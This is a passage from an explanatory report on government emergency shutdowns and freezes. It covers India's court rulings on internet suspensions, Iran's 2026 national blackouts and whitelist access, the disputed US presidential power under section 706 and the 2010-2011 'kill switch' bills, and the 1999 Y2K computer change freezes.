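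The court ruled in January 2020 that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet. Officials must publish every suspension order so that people can challenge it. A suspension must be necessary and proportionate and cannot be indefinite, and the review committee must reconsider it at least every seven working days.

The court told officials to review their own orders under the new principles, but did not order them to reconnect Kashmir. Later that month they restored slow mobile internet, but only for a whitelist of a few hundred sites. Full-speed mobile service returned in February 2021, eighteen months after the cut. Although Bhasin won on almost every legal principle, the ruling did little to speed up the return of normal service.

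Evidence on compliance is mostly poor. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that neither the home ministry nor the telecoms department kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered. It recommended a study of whether shutdowns worked, and asked for retired judges and other outsiders on the review committees. The 2024 rules still provide only for officials on those committees. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian group, examined the three years after the Bhasin ruling and found that 18 of India's 28 states had ordered shutdowns and that 11 of those 18 had not published their orders.

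Officials can also easily avoid the time limit by issuing a new order when the old one expires. During ethnic violence in 2023, the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of seven months through a series of short orders.

Courts have sometimes intervened faster. In December 2019 the high court in Assam ordered the state to restore mobile internet after protests had subsided. In March 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended a West Bengal order that would have cut the internet for several hours on school exam days. The state wanted to prevent cheating, which was hard to present as a public emergency. These cases suggest that written rules help most when the stated reason is weak or the danger has visibly passed. Judges have been far more reluctant to question a government's claim that a security threat continues.

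### Iran's two blackouts of 2026

Iran's authorities cut off communications on January 8, as security forces began a violent crackdown on nationwide protests over a collapsing currency and high prices. NIAC (2026), an Iranian American advocacy group, reported that a human rights news agency in the United States counted at least 7,007 deaths, while the government counted 3,117.

Sources disagree about how long the first blackout lasted because access returned in stages. Madory saw the restrictions start to ease after about ten days. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the restoration to 25 January, and NIAC counts about 20 days until officials announced a partial relaxation. Heavy filtering continued through February.

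On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Iranian authorities cut the internet connection again within minutes. This second blackout lasted 88 days, until 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give 86 because their daily scans did not show a full collapse until 1 March. Madory (2026) points out in *Iran's Internet Blackout* that Libya's blackout in 2011 lasted nearly six months, although several reports call Iran's the longest national blackout. Libya had about a fifteenth of Iran's population, so Iran's was probably the largest by people affected.

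### Ministers who could not reconnect the country

President Masoud Pezeshkian had campaigned on loosening internet restrictions, and he formally heads the Supreme National Security Council, which approved the blackout. But appointees of the supreme leader dominate the council. The Daily Herald's *Iran internet blackout tightens military's grip on civilian life* reported that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with wide political power, had led the decision to cut access and was overruling the civilian government. Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref publicly called for an end to the restrictions, and the communications ministry said it was not the source of them.

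The legal basis was unclear as well. A former communications minister has said he opposed the 2019 blackout but that a resolution of the council made it lawful. Filterwatch's *The Dubious Legality of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2024) argues, however, that Iranian law gives no authority the power to disrupt internet services. NIAC wrote in late April that no single body had taken responsibility for keeping the country offline. Because no official admitted to making the decision, critics had nobody to persuade or sue.

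On 12 May Pezeshkian created a task force under Aref to take charge of internet policy. Eleven of its 15 members met on 25 May and voted nine to two to reconnect, according to ASL19's *Who Controls Iran's Internet?* (2026). Service began to return the next day.

Four members of an older internet policy council immediately complained about the decision to the Court of Administrative Justice, which ordered a halt to the reconnection until it had ruled. ASL19 notes that such orders normally prevent irreversible acts, like demolishing a building. According to i24NEWS's *Internet partially restored in Iran following presidential order*, Fars, a news agency linked to the Guards, argued that only the security council could reverse its own decisions.

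Nobody carried out the court's order, and access kept returning. On 28 May, connectivity was at about 86 percent of its level before the shutdown and traffic was at 40 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). The government ended the blackout without settling who had the right to do so. Talks on a lasting truce were also advancing at the time, which may have weakened the Guards' objections as much as the vote did.

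A communications official later announced that Iran would no longer shut down the internet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian communications official says internet blackouts are over*. By October, the government's spokesperson was saying that the authorities were deliberately slowing the internet because of war conditions and the threat of cyberattacks, according to Radio Farda's *رئیس مرکز ملی فضای مجازی مدعی شد سامانه‌هایی برای مقابله با استارلینک*.

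### The domestic network and the whitelist

Iran could sustain a long blackout because it had spent more than a decade building a fallback, a reduced system that keeps essential functions running while the main one is off. Its National Information Network connects Iranian users to banks, government services and approved websites inside the country. In 2012 Madory and a colleague found that the network used a type of private address that machines abroad cannot contact directly. The state also promoted domestic replacements for foreign apps, including the messaging app Bale, which has a claimed 34 million users.

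The fallback was unreliable at first. In January the authorities disrupted the domestic network too, and almost no foreign traffic got through. By the second blackout they had a working whitelist. Madory measured far more traffic than in January, though still a small fraction of normal, and it kept growing.

Officials and favoured supporters used "white" SIM cards with unfiltered access. In early March a government spokesperson said access was going to those who could "carry the voice of the government further". The security council then approved a paid service called Internet Pro for groups such as business owners, lawyers and doctors. A 50-gigabyte package cost about $11, according to DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026), and carriers identified each user by national ID and phone number. Many students and women who sold food or clothes online did not qualify.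 The national nursing organisation declined to take part.

These exceptions reduced the economic damage, which still ran to tens of millions of dollars a day. Madory argues that they also relieved pressure to end the blackout, because people with money and influence could get back online. The timing fits his argument, since the blackout continued for 48 days after a ceasefire on 8 April. But the whitelist also caused resentment, and ministers cited its unfairness when arguing to reconnect everyone. The whitelist probably helped the state keep the blackout going for weeks, though not permanently.

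### Whether blackouts reduce unrest

Governments cut connections when they expect trouble, so the effect of a blackout is hard to isolate. If violence rises afterwards, the blackout may have contributed to it, or the government may have predicted it correctly.

The researcher Jan Rydzak compared the dates of 2016 shutdowns in Indian states with daily protest records. Violent protest tended to increase during shutdowns, while the results for peaceful demonstrations were mixed. He suggested that losing communications pushes people towards violence because a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot. Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo later found no consistent fall in protest after shutdowns in several African countries.

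Anita Gohdes compared the timing of Syria's national internet blackouts between 2011 and 2013 with daily counts of documented killings, and found that government forces killed more people around the time of the blackouts. She concluded that the government was timing the blackouts to support its offensives. A blackout may therefore help a government's forces even if it doesn't calm the public.

Iran's January blackout adds little to this evidence. In one published count, documented protests fell from more than 100 to zero, but the blackout also stopped people from documenting them. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, expects more reports of protests and killings to emerge as people reconnect (*Has Iran really restored internet access*, 2026). Protests probably did decline in January, but security forces were killing thousands of people at the time, which alone could have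 caused the decline.

The studies undermine the general claim that blackouts restore order, though they don't rule out that a short, local blackout sometimes prevents a rumour from starting a riot. No government appears to have published data that supports the general claim.

### Security reasons and legal objections

Officials most often cite national security or public safety. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said early in the war that the authorities sometimes restricted access "to protect people and facilities". Tasnim, another news agency linked to the Guards, claimed that the blackout stopped "domestic traitors" from communicating with foreign spies.

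NIAC considers this reasoning much stronger for the first weeks of the war than for January or the period after the ceasefire. A country under air attack has a plausible reason to restrict communications. But the whitelist weakened the argument, because officials kept their access even though they were the most likely targets for hackers. Annahar's *Iran’s internet battle exposes a deep power struggle within the regime* (2026) adds that several assassinations took place during the blackout, so it did not provide full protection, though nobody can say whether there would have been more without it.

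International human rights law requires restrictions to be based in law, necessary and proportionate. According to UN Geneva's *UN warns of rising internet shutdowns as digital blackouts spread worldwide* (2026), the UN human rights office found in 2022 that shutdowns rarely meet these conditions. The harms the office described included hospitals that could not reach doctors in an emergency and protesters who could not call for help. Proportionality is the hardest condition for a national blackout to meet, because nearly everyone it cuts off has nothing to do with the threat.

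Some courts agree, including the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS, which ruled in 2025 that shutdowns in Senegal had been illegal. Such rulings usually come long after service has returned, so they can only discourage future blackouts. A rule in Bangladesh directly forbids shutting down internet access "under any circumstance". A future government could repeal it, but would have to do so openly.

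### Consent and coercion

Iran's wartime blackout was largely feasible by the four-part test. The security council approved it, the carriers obeyed, and it lasted until the president's task force ended it. The 2001 grounding of American aircraft also did well on the test, but people obeyed the two orders for very different reasons.

In 2001 the FAA didn't need threats to make airlines and most pilots comply. Iran's telecom carriers, by contrast, knew what had happened to Irancell's chief executive, and ordinary users could neither challenge the order in an independent court nor vote out the people responsible for it. Because the state could punish refusal, their compliance is weak evidence of whether they thought the blackout was justified.

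Many shutdowns involve both coercion and consent. Indian carriers obey shutdown orders because their licences require it, but their customers can sue and sometimes win. Violating American air traffic orders also carries legal penalties. Consent differs from coercion in that people affected by an order can question it without serious risk, and most of them still go along with it.

Coercion also takes continuing effort. During its blackout, Iran had to jam satellite signals, arrest people who sold connections, and decide which professions deserved access. Users who saw no good reason for the cut kept looking for ways around it, and a black market grew to serve them.

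## The disputed American power to shut down the internet

No American president has ordered a national internet blackout, and it is unclear whether one legally could. The likeliest legal basis is a Second World War law that nobody has tested against the internet. In 2010 three senators proposed a bill that would have given the president a narrower emergency power to respond to cyberattacks. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch", and Congress never passed it.

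### A wartime law

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 originally let the president close or take over radio stations in a war or other national emergency, but not telephone or telegraph lines. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended extending the power to those lines. Thousands of independent companies owned them, and the armed forces might need a line too urgently to negotiate a contract.

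The committee's precedent was President Woodrow Wilson's 1918 takeover of the country's telephone and telegraph systems, which put them under the postmaster general while the companies' own staff kept them running. The committee expected the government to need particular lines and wrote that no agency planned to take over communications in general. Congress passed the extension in January 1942.

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, still treats wire and radio differently:

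| | Wire | Radio |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States | President proclaims a war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or acts to preserve neutrality |
| Powers | Suspend rules, close facilities, or put them under government control | The same |
| Time limit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress decides | None |

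The president must consider the action necessary for national security or defence, but needs no approval from a court or Congress. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if they meant to harm the country. Owners get compensation when the government uses or controls their equipment, but the law does not clearly provide any when the government only closes a network.

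Congress's right to end the wire powers early may also be unenforceable. That right depends on a resolution that does not go to the president for signature, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar way of overriding the executive.

### Whether it covers the internet

The case for a broad reading starts with the U.S. Congress' *Communications Act 1934*, which defines wire communication as sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, including the related equipment and services. That describes most internet traffic. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* accordingly applies the wire clause to the internet and the radio clause to mobile phone networks. On this reading, a president could close mobile networks after a disaster, even without a threat of war.

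The law's history supports a narrower reading, because Congress wanted to give the armed forces quick access to particular lines. A court might hesitate to read that as a power to disconnect most of the population, especially given the constitutional protection of free speech. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, warned that a president might use the law this way, but acknowledged that it "has not been directly applied to the internet", according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*.

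The "threat of war" requirement may be a weak restraint. JURIST's legal commentary *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act does not define war or national emergency in a way that would limit a president.

A national shutdown would also be hard to carry out because the United States has far more independent networks and foreign connections than Egypt had in 2011. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, considered it technically impossible to turn off the whole internet, but possible to shut down websites and servers and block much of the public's access.

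### The 2010 bill

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman (independent), Susan Collins (Republican) and Tom Carper (Democrat) introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. At a hearing five days later, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Cyber Security—2010* (2011), Collins criticised the administration for relying on section 706 in a cyberattack, since a serious attack on the power grid might not amount to a threat of war. Philip Reitinger, a senior homeland security official, answered that the president had other legal powers, but conceded that most were old or not designed for the purpose.

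According to the Senate committee's report, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), section 706 let a president shut down a network but did not clearly let him order anything milder, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic. It also did not clearly let him give orders to companies outside communications, such as power station operators.

Under the bill, the president could declare a national cyber emergency if an attack on the most critical systems was under way or imminent. These were systems whose disruption would cause a catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security judged this by factors such as more than 2,500 immediate deaths or $25 billion in first-year losses. The president had to tell Congress what the threat was and why existing defences were inadequate. A new centre in the department could then issue orders, using the least disruptive means. Companies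 could propose an equally effective alternative, and those that complied would get some protection from lawsuits. The measures expired after 30 days unless the president renewed them, and after 120 days they needed Congress's approval.

Within about a day of the bill's introduction, CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) already grouped it with earlier "kill switch" proposals. One of these, from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, would have let the government order "the disconnection" of certain networks. The trade group TechAmerica warned of "the potential for absolute power". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which campaigns for online freedoms, feared that the new bill would also let officials shut down or limit traffic on private networks.

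That fear was exaggerated but not baseless. The bill barred the government from taking over private systems, but it did not list the permitted emergency measures, and it covered parts of telecom networks. The government could conceivably have ordered one of the covered systems disconnected if nothing milder would work. The bill did not require Congress to approve extensions beyond 120 days until it was amended two weeks after its introduction, and by then the nickname was already in circulation.

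Lieberman replied that the president arguably had a kill switch already. In his committee statement on S. 3480, he called the bill a "scalpel" that would spare the president from using the "sledgehammer" of section 706. The committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet from the sponsors, argued that the bill would make a president "far less likely" to use the older law. But the bill added a narrower power without removing the broader one, so this was a prediction about how presidents would behave.

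The committee approved the bill unanimously on 24 June but did not publish its report until 15 December, when that Congress had less than three weeks left. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

### Egypt and the 2011 version

Six weeks later Egypt's government took most of the country offline, giving Americans a real example of what a kill switch might do. Bloomberg (2011) reported that the blackout stirred opposition to the bill among some businesses and consumer groups.

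On 17 February 2011 the sponsors introduced a nearly identical bill under a new name, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. It let companies challenge the classification of their systems as critical in federal court, and it stated that no president or other federal official "shall have the authority to shut down the Internet". In the text printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011), this clause applied despite section 706, so the bill would have limited that older power as well.

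The disclaimer conceded little, because Collins herself noted that experts doubted whether anyone could shut down the American internet. It also did not say whether disconnecting one city or one carrier would count as a shutdown. Moscaritolo (2011), in *Updated cybersecurity bill draws continued criticism*, reported that critics still feared the bill would give a president the kind of authority Egypt's government had used. Civil liberties groups continued to oppose any broad government authority over the internet, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011).

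The White House also undercut the sponsors. Its own cybersecurity proposal of May 2011 included no emergency power because, as Lieberman explained in the committee's hearing *Protecting Cyberspace* (2012), the administration believed the president already had one. Collins said this "baffles me". Two days later CDT's president, Leslie Harris, told a House hearing that the administration had "wisely left out" a shutdown power (Harris (2011), in *Statement of Leslie Harris*). Unlike the White House, which thought its existing power was enough, CDT did not want it to have a shutdown power at all.

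The 2011 bill got no further than a hearing, according to LegiScan's *US SB413* (2011). The kill-switch dispute was only part of the reason. More than 50 draft cybersecurity laws were circulating in Congress, and agencies and committees had overlapping claims to the subject, according to a news report reposted in Infowarrior's *Senate debates president's power during cyber-attack*. Lieberman and Collins dropped the emergency powers from their next bill, in 2012, but opponents still blocked it in the Senate, largely over security standards for private companies.

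### San Francisco's stations and a secret protocol

On 11 August 2011, while Congress argued over national shutdown powers, the local railway Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) turned off mobile service in several underground stations in San Francisco for about three hours. It expected a demonstration over a fatal shooting by its police and wanted to stop protesters from coordinating. BART asked no one's permission, and it did not need the carriers' help because it controlled the underground transmission equipment. Passengers uninvolved in the protest were also unable to call emergency services from their phones.

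In 2012 the FCC asked for public comments on when authorities should be able to interrupt mobile service, but it did not follow up with a binding rule. BART's board limited future cuts to extraordinary circumstances. In 2013 California passed a law that generally requires a government body to get a court order before interrupting communications. In an emergency that immediately threatens life, officials can act first but must then go to a judge.

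The cut also drew attention to Standard Operating Procedure 303, a voluntary federal process for shutting down and restoring mobile networks in an emergency, for example when someone might use a phone signal to set off a bomb (Midpage (2015)). It sets out how officials and carriers coordinate a shutdown, whereas section 706 would let a president compel one. BART had not used the procedure, but its action prompted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) to request the text in July 2012 under the Freedom of Information Act.

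The Department of Homeland Security released a version with most of the text blacked out, arguing that someone who knew the procedure could impersonate an official, get around the identity checks and cause a bomb to go off. EPIC (2013) replied that the risk to unidentified people near "a nonexistent bomb" was too speculative to justify secrecy. A district court agreed with EPIC, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in February 2015. The law exempts law-enforcement records if releasing them could endanger "any individual", and the appeals court held that the department did not have to identify the person at risk (Justia, *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS*, 2015).

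The appeals court sent the case back so that the lower court could decide whether any parts of the document were safe to release. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016, and the group received portions of the document that July, according to EPIC's *Internet Kill Switch*. The bomb argument is a good reason to hide how officials prove their identity to a carrier, but a weaker reason to hide what kind of danger justifies a shutdown, because knowing that wouldn't enable anyone to fake an order.

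### The power, its wording or its secrecy

The main complaint about the wireless protocol was its secrecy, since EPIC sued to read it, not to abolish it. Secrecy cannot explain the opposition to the Lieberman–Collins bills, which were public. But the administration did add to the distrust by refusing to name the emergency powers it was relying on, apart from the 1934 Act.

Vague wording explains more of the opposition. Civil liberties groups asked the sponsors for stronger protections for speech and privacy, and the sponsors added several. But these did not satisfy the critics, and section 706, though much vaguer than either bill, had attracted little public protest for decades.

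Critics therefore objected most persistently to the power itself, at least over networks that people use to speak and organise. Harris told Congress that policies that suit the power grid or banks might not suit those networks. The bills put power stations and telecom networks under the same emergency procedure. A bill limited to industrial control systems might have met less resistance, although businesses would probably still have objected to the compulsory security standards.

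Sponsors and critics also disagreed about how a clear statute would affect a president. The sponsors expected precise limits to restrain him. But precise rules can also make a power easier to use, because officials and companies no longer have to worry that an order is illegal. Nobody can settle this from the American record, since no president has used either kind of power against the internet. Requiring a judge's approval may make such a power more acceptable, as California's law normally does before authorities can cut service.

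### The law in 2026

Members of both parties have since tried to narrow section 706. In September 2020, Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group introduced a bill to amend it (Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*). A House bill from Representative Anna Eshoo would have allowed action only against "an imminent and specific threat" to life or national security, and required the president to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours (Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*). Orders would have lapsed after 48 hours unless Congress or its leaders approved them, and telecom providers and their customers would have received compensation (a one-page summary from Eshoo's office, *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*). Neither bill became law.

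The lawyer Matthew Conaty told GBH that he knew of no active campaign for reform as of April 2025 (*How a century-old law could be used to assert presidential control*, 2025). The official notes in the March 2026 U.S. Code list no change to the president's closing powers since 1951. An executive order lets the director of the White House science office exercise those powers, but only after the president makes the required proclamation.

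The phrase "kill switch" has lost some of its stigma, since the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act chose it as a title. But the question from 2010, whether section 706 covers the internet, is still open. A carrier that refused a section 706 order to disconnect its internet customers would risk prosecution, and a judge would have to settle the question during an emergency.

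## Freezing computer changes for the year 2000

In the last months of 1999, banks, phone companies and government agencies in many countries stopped altering their computers, most of them on their own initiative. Their services kept running, so these change freezes were much milder than a grounding or a blackout.

### The missing century

For decades programmers had stored years as two digits, so that 85 meant 1985. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, warned in 1998 that computers using two-digit years might mistake 2000 for 1900 or some other year (SEC's *Policy Statement on Regulatory Moratorium to Facilitate the Year 2000 Conversion*). A program that calculated ages by subtraction would give the age of somebody born in 1965 as 34 in 1999 (99 − 65) and as −65 in 2000 (0 − 65). People called the problem Y2K, short for "year 2000".

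Each error was simple, but finding them all took years. Bell Atlantic, a phone company that served the American east coast from Maine to Virginia, spent four years and $500 million searching almost 300 million lines of code and fixing more than 10,000 pieces of network equipment, according to *Carrier nears finish line for Y2K fixes* (Jackson, 1999).

Organisations then had to test the repairs. CIO's *Deep Freeze* describes how P&O Australia shut down all its networks, moved their clocks past the new year, and had staff work as normal before setting everything back. A later change could break a system that had passed such a test. Jacob Lew, who ran the White House budget office, warned senators that changes could undo repairs and take staff away from unfinished ones (Lew 1999, *Statement of Jacob J. Lew*).

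A freeze also made failures easier to diagnose. Wal Collins of the Australian Taxation Office wanted to rule out other changes so that staff who saw a fault in January could be reasonably sure the date had caused it. Wachovia, an American bank, also worried about its reputation. Its chief information officer said customers might blame Y2K for even a "blip" from a new installation (American Banker's *When the Dust Settles in 2000, Expect a Flurry of Tech Projects* (1999)).

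### Dates, exemptions and command centres

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set out detailed rules more than a year ahead in *Procedures to Manage the Risks Posed by Changes to Information Systems* (1998). From 1 October 1999 to 31 March 2000, staff could change a system only if the change was critical to the business and approved. The managers responsible for the system reviewed each proposal with a central project office and took any serious disagreement to senior executives.

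Staff could still make emergency fixes but normally had to tell the project office within two business days. Between 19 December and 15 January they needed approval for routine maintenance, which was otherwise exempt. The Federal Reserve expected a backlog and planned to decide before the end of 1999 which projects would go first in April.

Other organisations chose their own dates. Jackson, American Banker and CIO reported these plans during 1999:

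| Organisation | Planned freeze | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Atlantic | 1 November to the end of February | No changes to systems |
| Wachovia | 1 October to February at the earliest | No new technology releases, but development continued |
| Northern Trust, a Chicago bank | From 19 September | Critical software first, the rest from mid-November |
| St George Bank, Australia | 1 October to 17 January | Until 15 March for clearing payments between banks |
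| AMP, an Australian insurer | About August to April | Tightest from November to February |
| Australian Taxation Office | Mid-November to mid-January | Emergency changes and some maintenance allowed |

Several freezes lasted until the end of February or later, partly because some software might not recognise 2000 as a leap year.

Organisations also prepared for failures that a freeze could not prevent. A rollback plan explains how to return a system to its last working version, which requires good copies of the software and data. The SEC proposed that large brokers keep extra copies of their trading records for the last two business days of 1999, and adopted its proposals with some modifications. Many other organisations set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year, which hid the fault without repairing it.

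Command centres gathered reports and sent people to fix problems. Bell Atlantic planned to staff one around the clock on risky dates, with direct links to the federal disaster agency, FEMA. According to Wells Fargo, which now owns the bank First Union, senior managers joined the staff at First Union's control centre in Charlotte at midnight. The federal government's centre had about 175 to 200 staff and rated each part of the economy green, yellow or red.

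The research firm Gartner found that only 5 percent of companies worldwide planned a complete freeze, according to Computerworld's *Y2K*. Health Care of Australia was willing to install new software as late as mid-December if staff repeated the date tests, though this made each installation more expensive. Consolidated Press Holdings, another Australian company, planned no freeze, and its head of technology asked "Why panic?" It is unclear how much the freezes contributed to the quiet new year, because nobody appears to have compared failures at companies that froze their systems with those at companies that did not.

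A freeze could cause a rush of risky work beforehand. In *End of year freeze*, a message to other network engineers, Donelan (1999) reported that friends at several carriers had made a big push to finish changes before 23 December. Salespeople had kept promising customers new connections during the freeze.

### Who had the authority

Company managers made most of the decisions about freezes. Federal regulators did not require securities firms to freeze their software, according to WatersTechnology's *Y2K Code Freeze On For Many Segments Of The Industry*. The industry's trade association suggested 1 October as a planning date for its 740 members but described the date as flexible.

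Regulators had other ways to apply pressure. An executive at Open Solutions, which sold banking software, complained that established banks had to "go crawling on their hands and knees to their regulators" before installing a new system. He was losing sales, so he may have exaggerated. Commissioner Laura Unger explained in American Banker's *In Brief: SEC Official Discusses Y2K-Related Measures* that the SEC could shut down securities firms that were not ready after 15 October. That threat applied to firms that had not repaired their systems, not to firms that kept changing them.

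Regulators also limited rule changes, because these often force companies to reprogram their computers. The SEC announced that no new rule requiring major reprogramming would take effect between 1 June 1999 and 31 March 2000. Unger said the SEC had never before halted rulemaking for such a reason. The SEC kept the right to make exceptions in an emergency, did not bind the stock exchanges, and said nobody could enforce the promise in court. The Federal Reserve urged Congress and the other banking agencies to limit such changes as well, according to American Banker's *Fed Urges Year 2000 Regulatory Slowdown*.

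Lew (1999) extended the policy to the rest of the executive branch in May 1999 with *Minimizing Regulatory and Information Technology Requirements That Could Affect Progress*. He asked agencies to consider postponing rules that could disrupt Y2K work, as far as the law allowed, and to change their own systems only where "absolutely necessary". Some agencies had considered sending January's payments in December in case their computers failed. The administration rejected the idea, mainly because it would have required reprogramming the payment systems.

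Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, could not freeze its systems without delaying reforms that Congress had ordered. In July 1998 its administrator, Nancy-Ann Min DeParle, told a House subcommittee that new payment systems for outpatient hospital care and home nursing would have to wait (Hospital Home Health's *Min DeParle minces no words*). The subcommittee's chairman was unhappy about the delay, which was to last until at least April 2000 (Relias Media's *HCFA*). The agency had warned that it might postpone routine increases in payments to doctors and hospitals too, but later put these back on schedule because the repairs were going well (Relias Media's *HCFA says Medicare provider*). Unlike a bank, which could postpone its own projects without asking anyone, Medicare needed Congress to tolerate a delay that affected hospitals and patients.

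In February 1998 President Bill Clinton created a council, chaired by John Koskinen, to coordinate this work. Koskinen's tasks were to oversee federal agencies, speak for the government, coordinate with states and localities, and promote suitable federal help for private companies, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors. The council set up more than 25 working groups, which formed partnerships with over 250 organisations. It published surveys and progress reports but did not order private companies to freeze anything. A Senate committee on the problem considered government orders impractical except in industries that were already heavily regulated, because time was short and information went out of date quickly.

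### Two laws to reduce the fear of lawsuits

Early on, companies were reluctant to tell one another which products failed and how to fix them. They worried that cooperating with competitors would break antitrust law and that anyone who relied on their statements might sue.

Congress responded in October 1998 with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*. Anyone suing over a false statement about readiness now needed clear and convincing evidence that the speaker had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless (Thelen Reid's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act Enacted*). Claimants also could not use a company's formal readiness disclosure against the company to prove that the information in it was true (FindLaw's *Time Sensitive Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act Requirements*). The law gave some relief from antitrust rules as well.

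Several large phone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences on faults and tests. GAO's evidence that the law had helped came from the president's council and a technology trade association. Neither was neutral, but the new openness is what one would expect after the law removed obstacles to it.

The *Y2K Act*, passed in July 1999, governed lawsuits over Y2K failures. Claimants had to give 30 days' notice before suing, then wait another 60 if the defendant agreed to attempt a repair (FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*). The law restricted class actions and generally limited each defendant's liability to its own share of the blame. It capped punitive damages against individuals and small companies at $250,000 or three times the compensation,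 whichever was lower, unless the defendant had meant to cause harm. The act did not cover claims for personal injury or death, according to FindLaw's *The New Y2K Act*.

The 1999 law came too late to prompt most repairs, since federal agencies had finished work on 93 percent of their critical systems a month earlier. The law could still encourage a supplier to fix a fault before arguing about who was to blame. Neither law required a freeze or paid software companies for sales lost because of one, whereas airlines got a rescue package after the 2001 grounding.

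### Whether the money was wasted

Estimates of the total cost vary widely because organisations had no agreed way of counting. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collects several:

| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | About $100 billion | No figure given |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
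| Gartner | $150–225 billion | No figure given |
| A Newsweek journalist | No figure given | $500 billion |

The federal government's share came to $8.34 billion. In 1997 it had expected to spend $2.3 billion, when officials thought the problem mostly affected large, old computers. They later had to include desktop machines, telephone equipment and the chips built into other devices.

These sums were mainly for repairs and tests. The freezes cost much less, since they mostly delayed purchases. Software sellers lost the most. Open Solutions said its installations were coming to "a screeching halt". In a survey reported by Computerworld, 40 percent of respondents expected freezes to reduce their technology spending by 1 to 20 percent, but most of the money held back was to go to other technology projects.

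After the new year passed quietly, people asked whether the United States had overreacted. The best evidence that it had was that Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person and also had no serious disruption. Critics of a Californian power shutoff rarely have such a comparison.

The Senate committee gave several reasons why the comparison with other countries was misleading. The United States used more computers, and they were more closely connected. Countries that started late could use American tools and learn from American mistakes, and multinational companies had repaired their own systems there. Many organisations abroad did a lot of work in the last two months, switched to manual operation over the new year or set their clocks back. Some analysts thought Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

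The record of failures is also incomplete. Companies had no incentive to report problems they could fix quietly. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some. A lack of reports from a country that spent little is therefore weak evidence that its systems worked.

The critics were largely right about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the end of 1999, test results pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Much of the money spent on the chips therefore achieved little, though nobody could have known that without testing a good number of them.

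Ordinary software did fail where organisations had missed or neglected the date fault. An American spy satellite system could no longer process data and did not fully recover until 3 January. Equipment that warned pilots of dangerous changes in the wind stopped working at eight sites for about two hours. By mid-February Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and the agency traced most of them to doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems. A bank or benefits office that had done no repairs would probably have made similar errors on a much larger scale.

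Koskinen denied that the country had overspent, according to American Banker's *Banks Report Smooth Y2K Coversion*, and the Senate committee called the spending necessary. Both had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, so they were defending their own work. The evidence supports them on the main financial and government systems, but doesn't show that every repair was worth the money. Some of the spending went on equipment that companies would have bought anyway. An executive at Chase Manhattan said his bank would have modernised regardless, "although maybe a little later".

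### What made the freeze acceptable

A date known in advance let thousands of organisations plan for the same few months without negotiating, and it gave managers a natural time to end the freeze. It was useful in these ways even though Gartner expected only 10 percent of failures within two weeks of 1 January 2000, and more than half over the course of that year.

The fault was also common to everyone, so no company had to admit its products were unusually bad. Engineers could demonstrate it by setting a test computer's clock forward. People disagreed about how much would break, but hardly anyone could deny that the fault existed.

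A bank that postponed a project was also at less of a disadvantage if its competitors were doing the same. This explanation is limited because freezes varied so much and few were complete. Companies seem to have paused projects least where competition was strongest. American Banker reported that many banks had not interrupted their internet plans for Y2K, and an Australian industry group said most companies knew they could not take six months off because of the opportunities in online commerce.

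A short freeze caused little disruption because staff kept working. Wachovia and Dime Savings Bank, for example, continued to develop software to install in 2000. Even so, one consultant thought banks might need as long as six years to catch up on the work they had put off.

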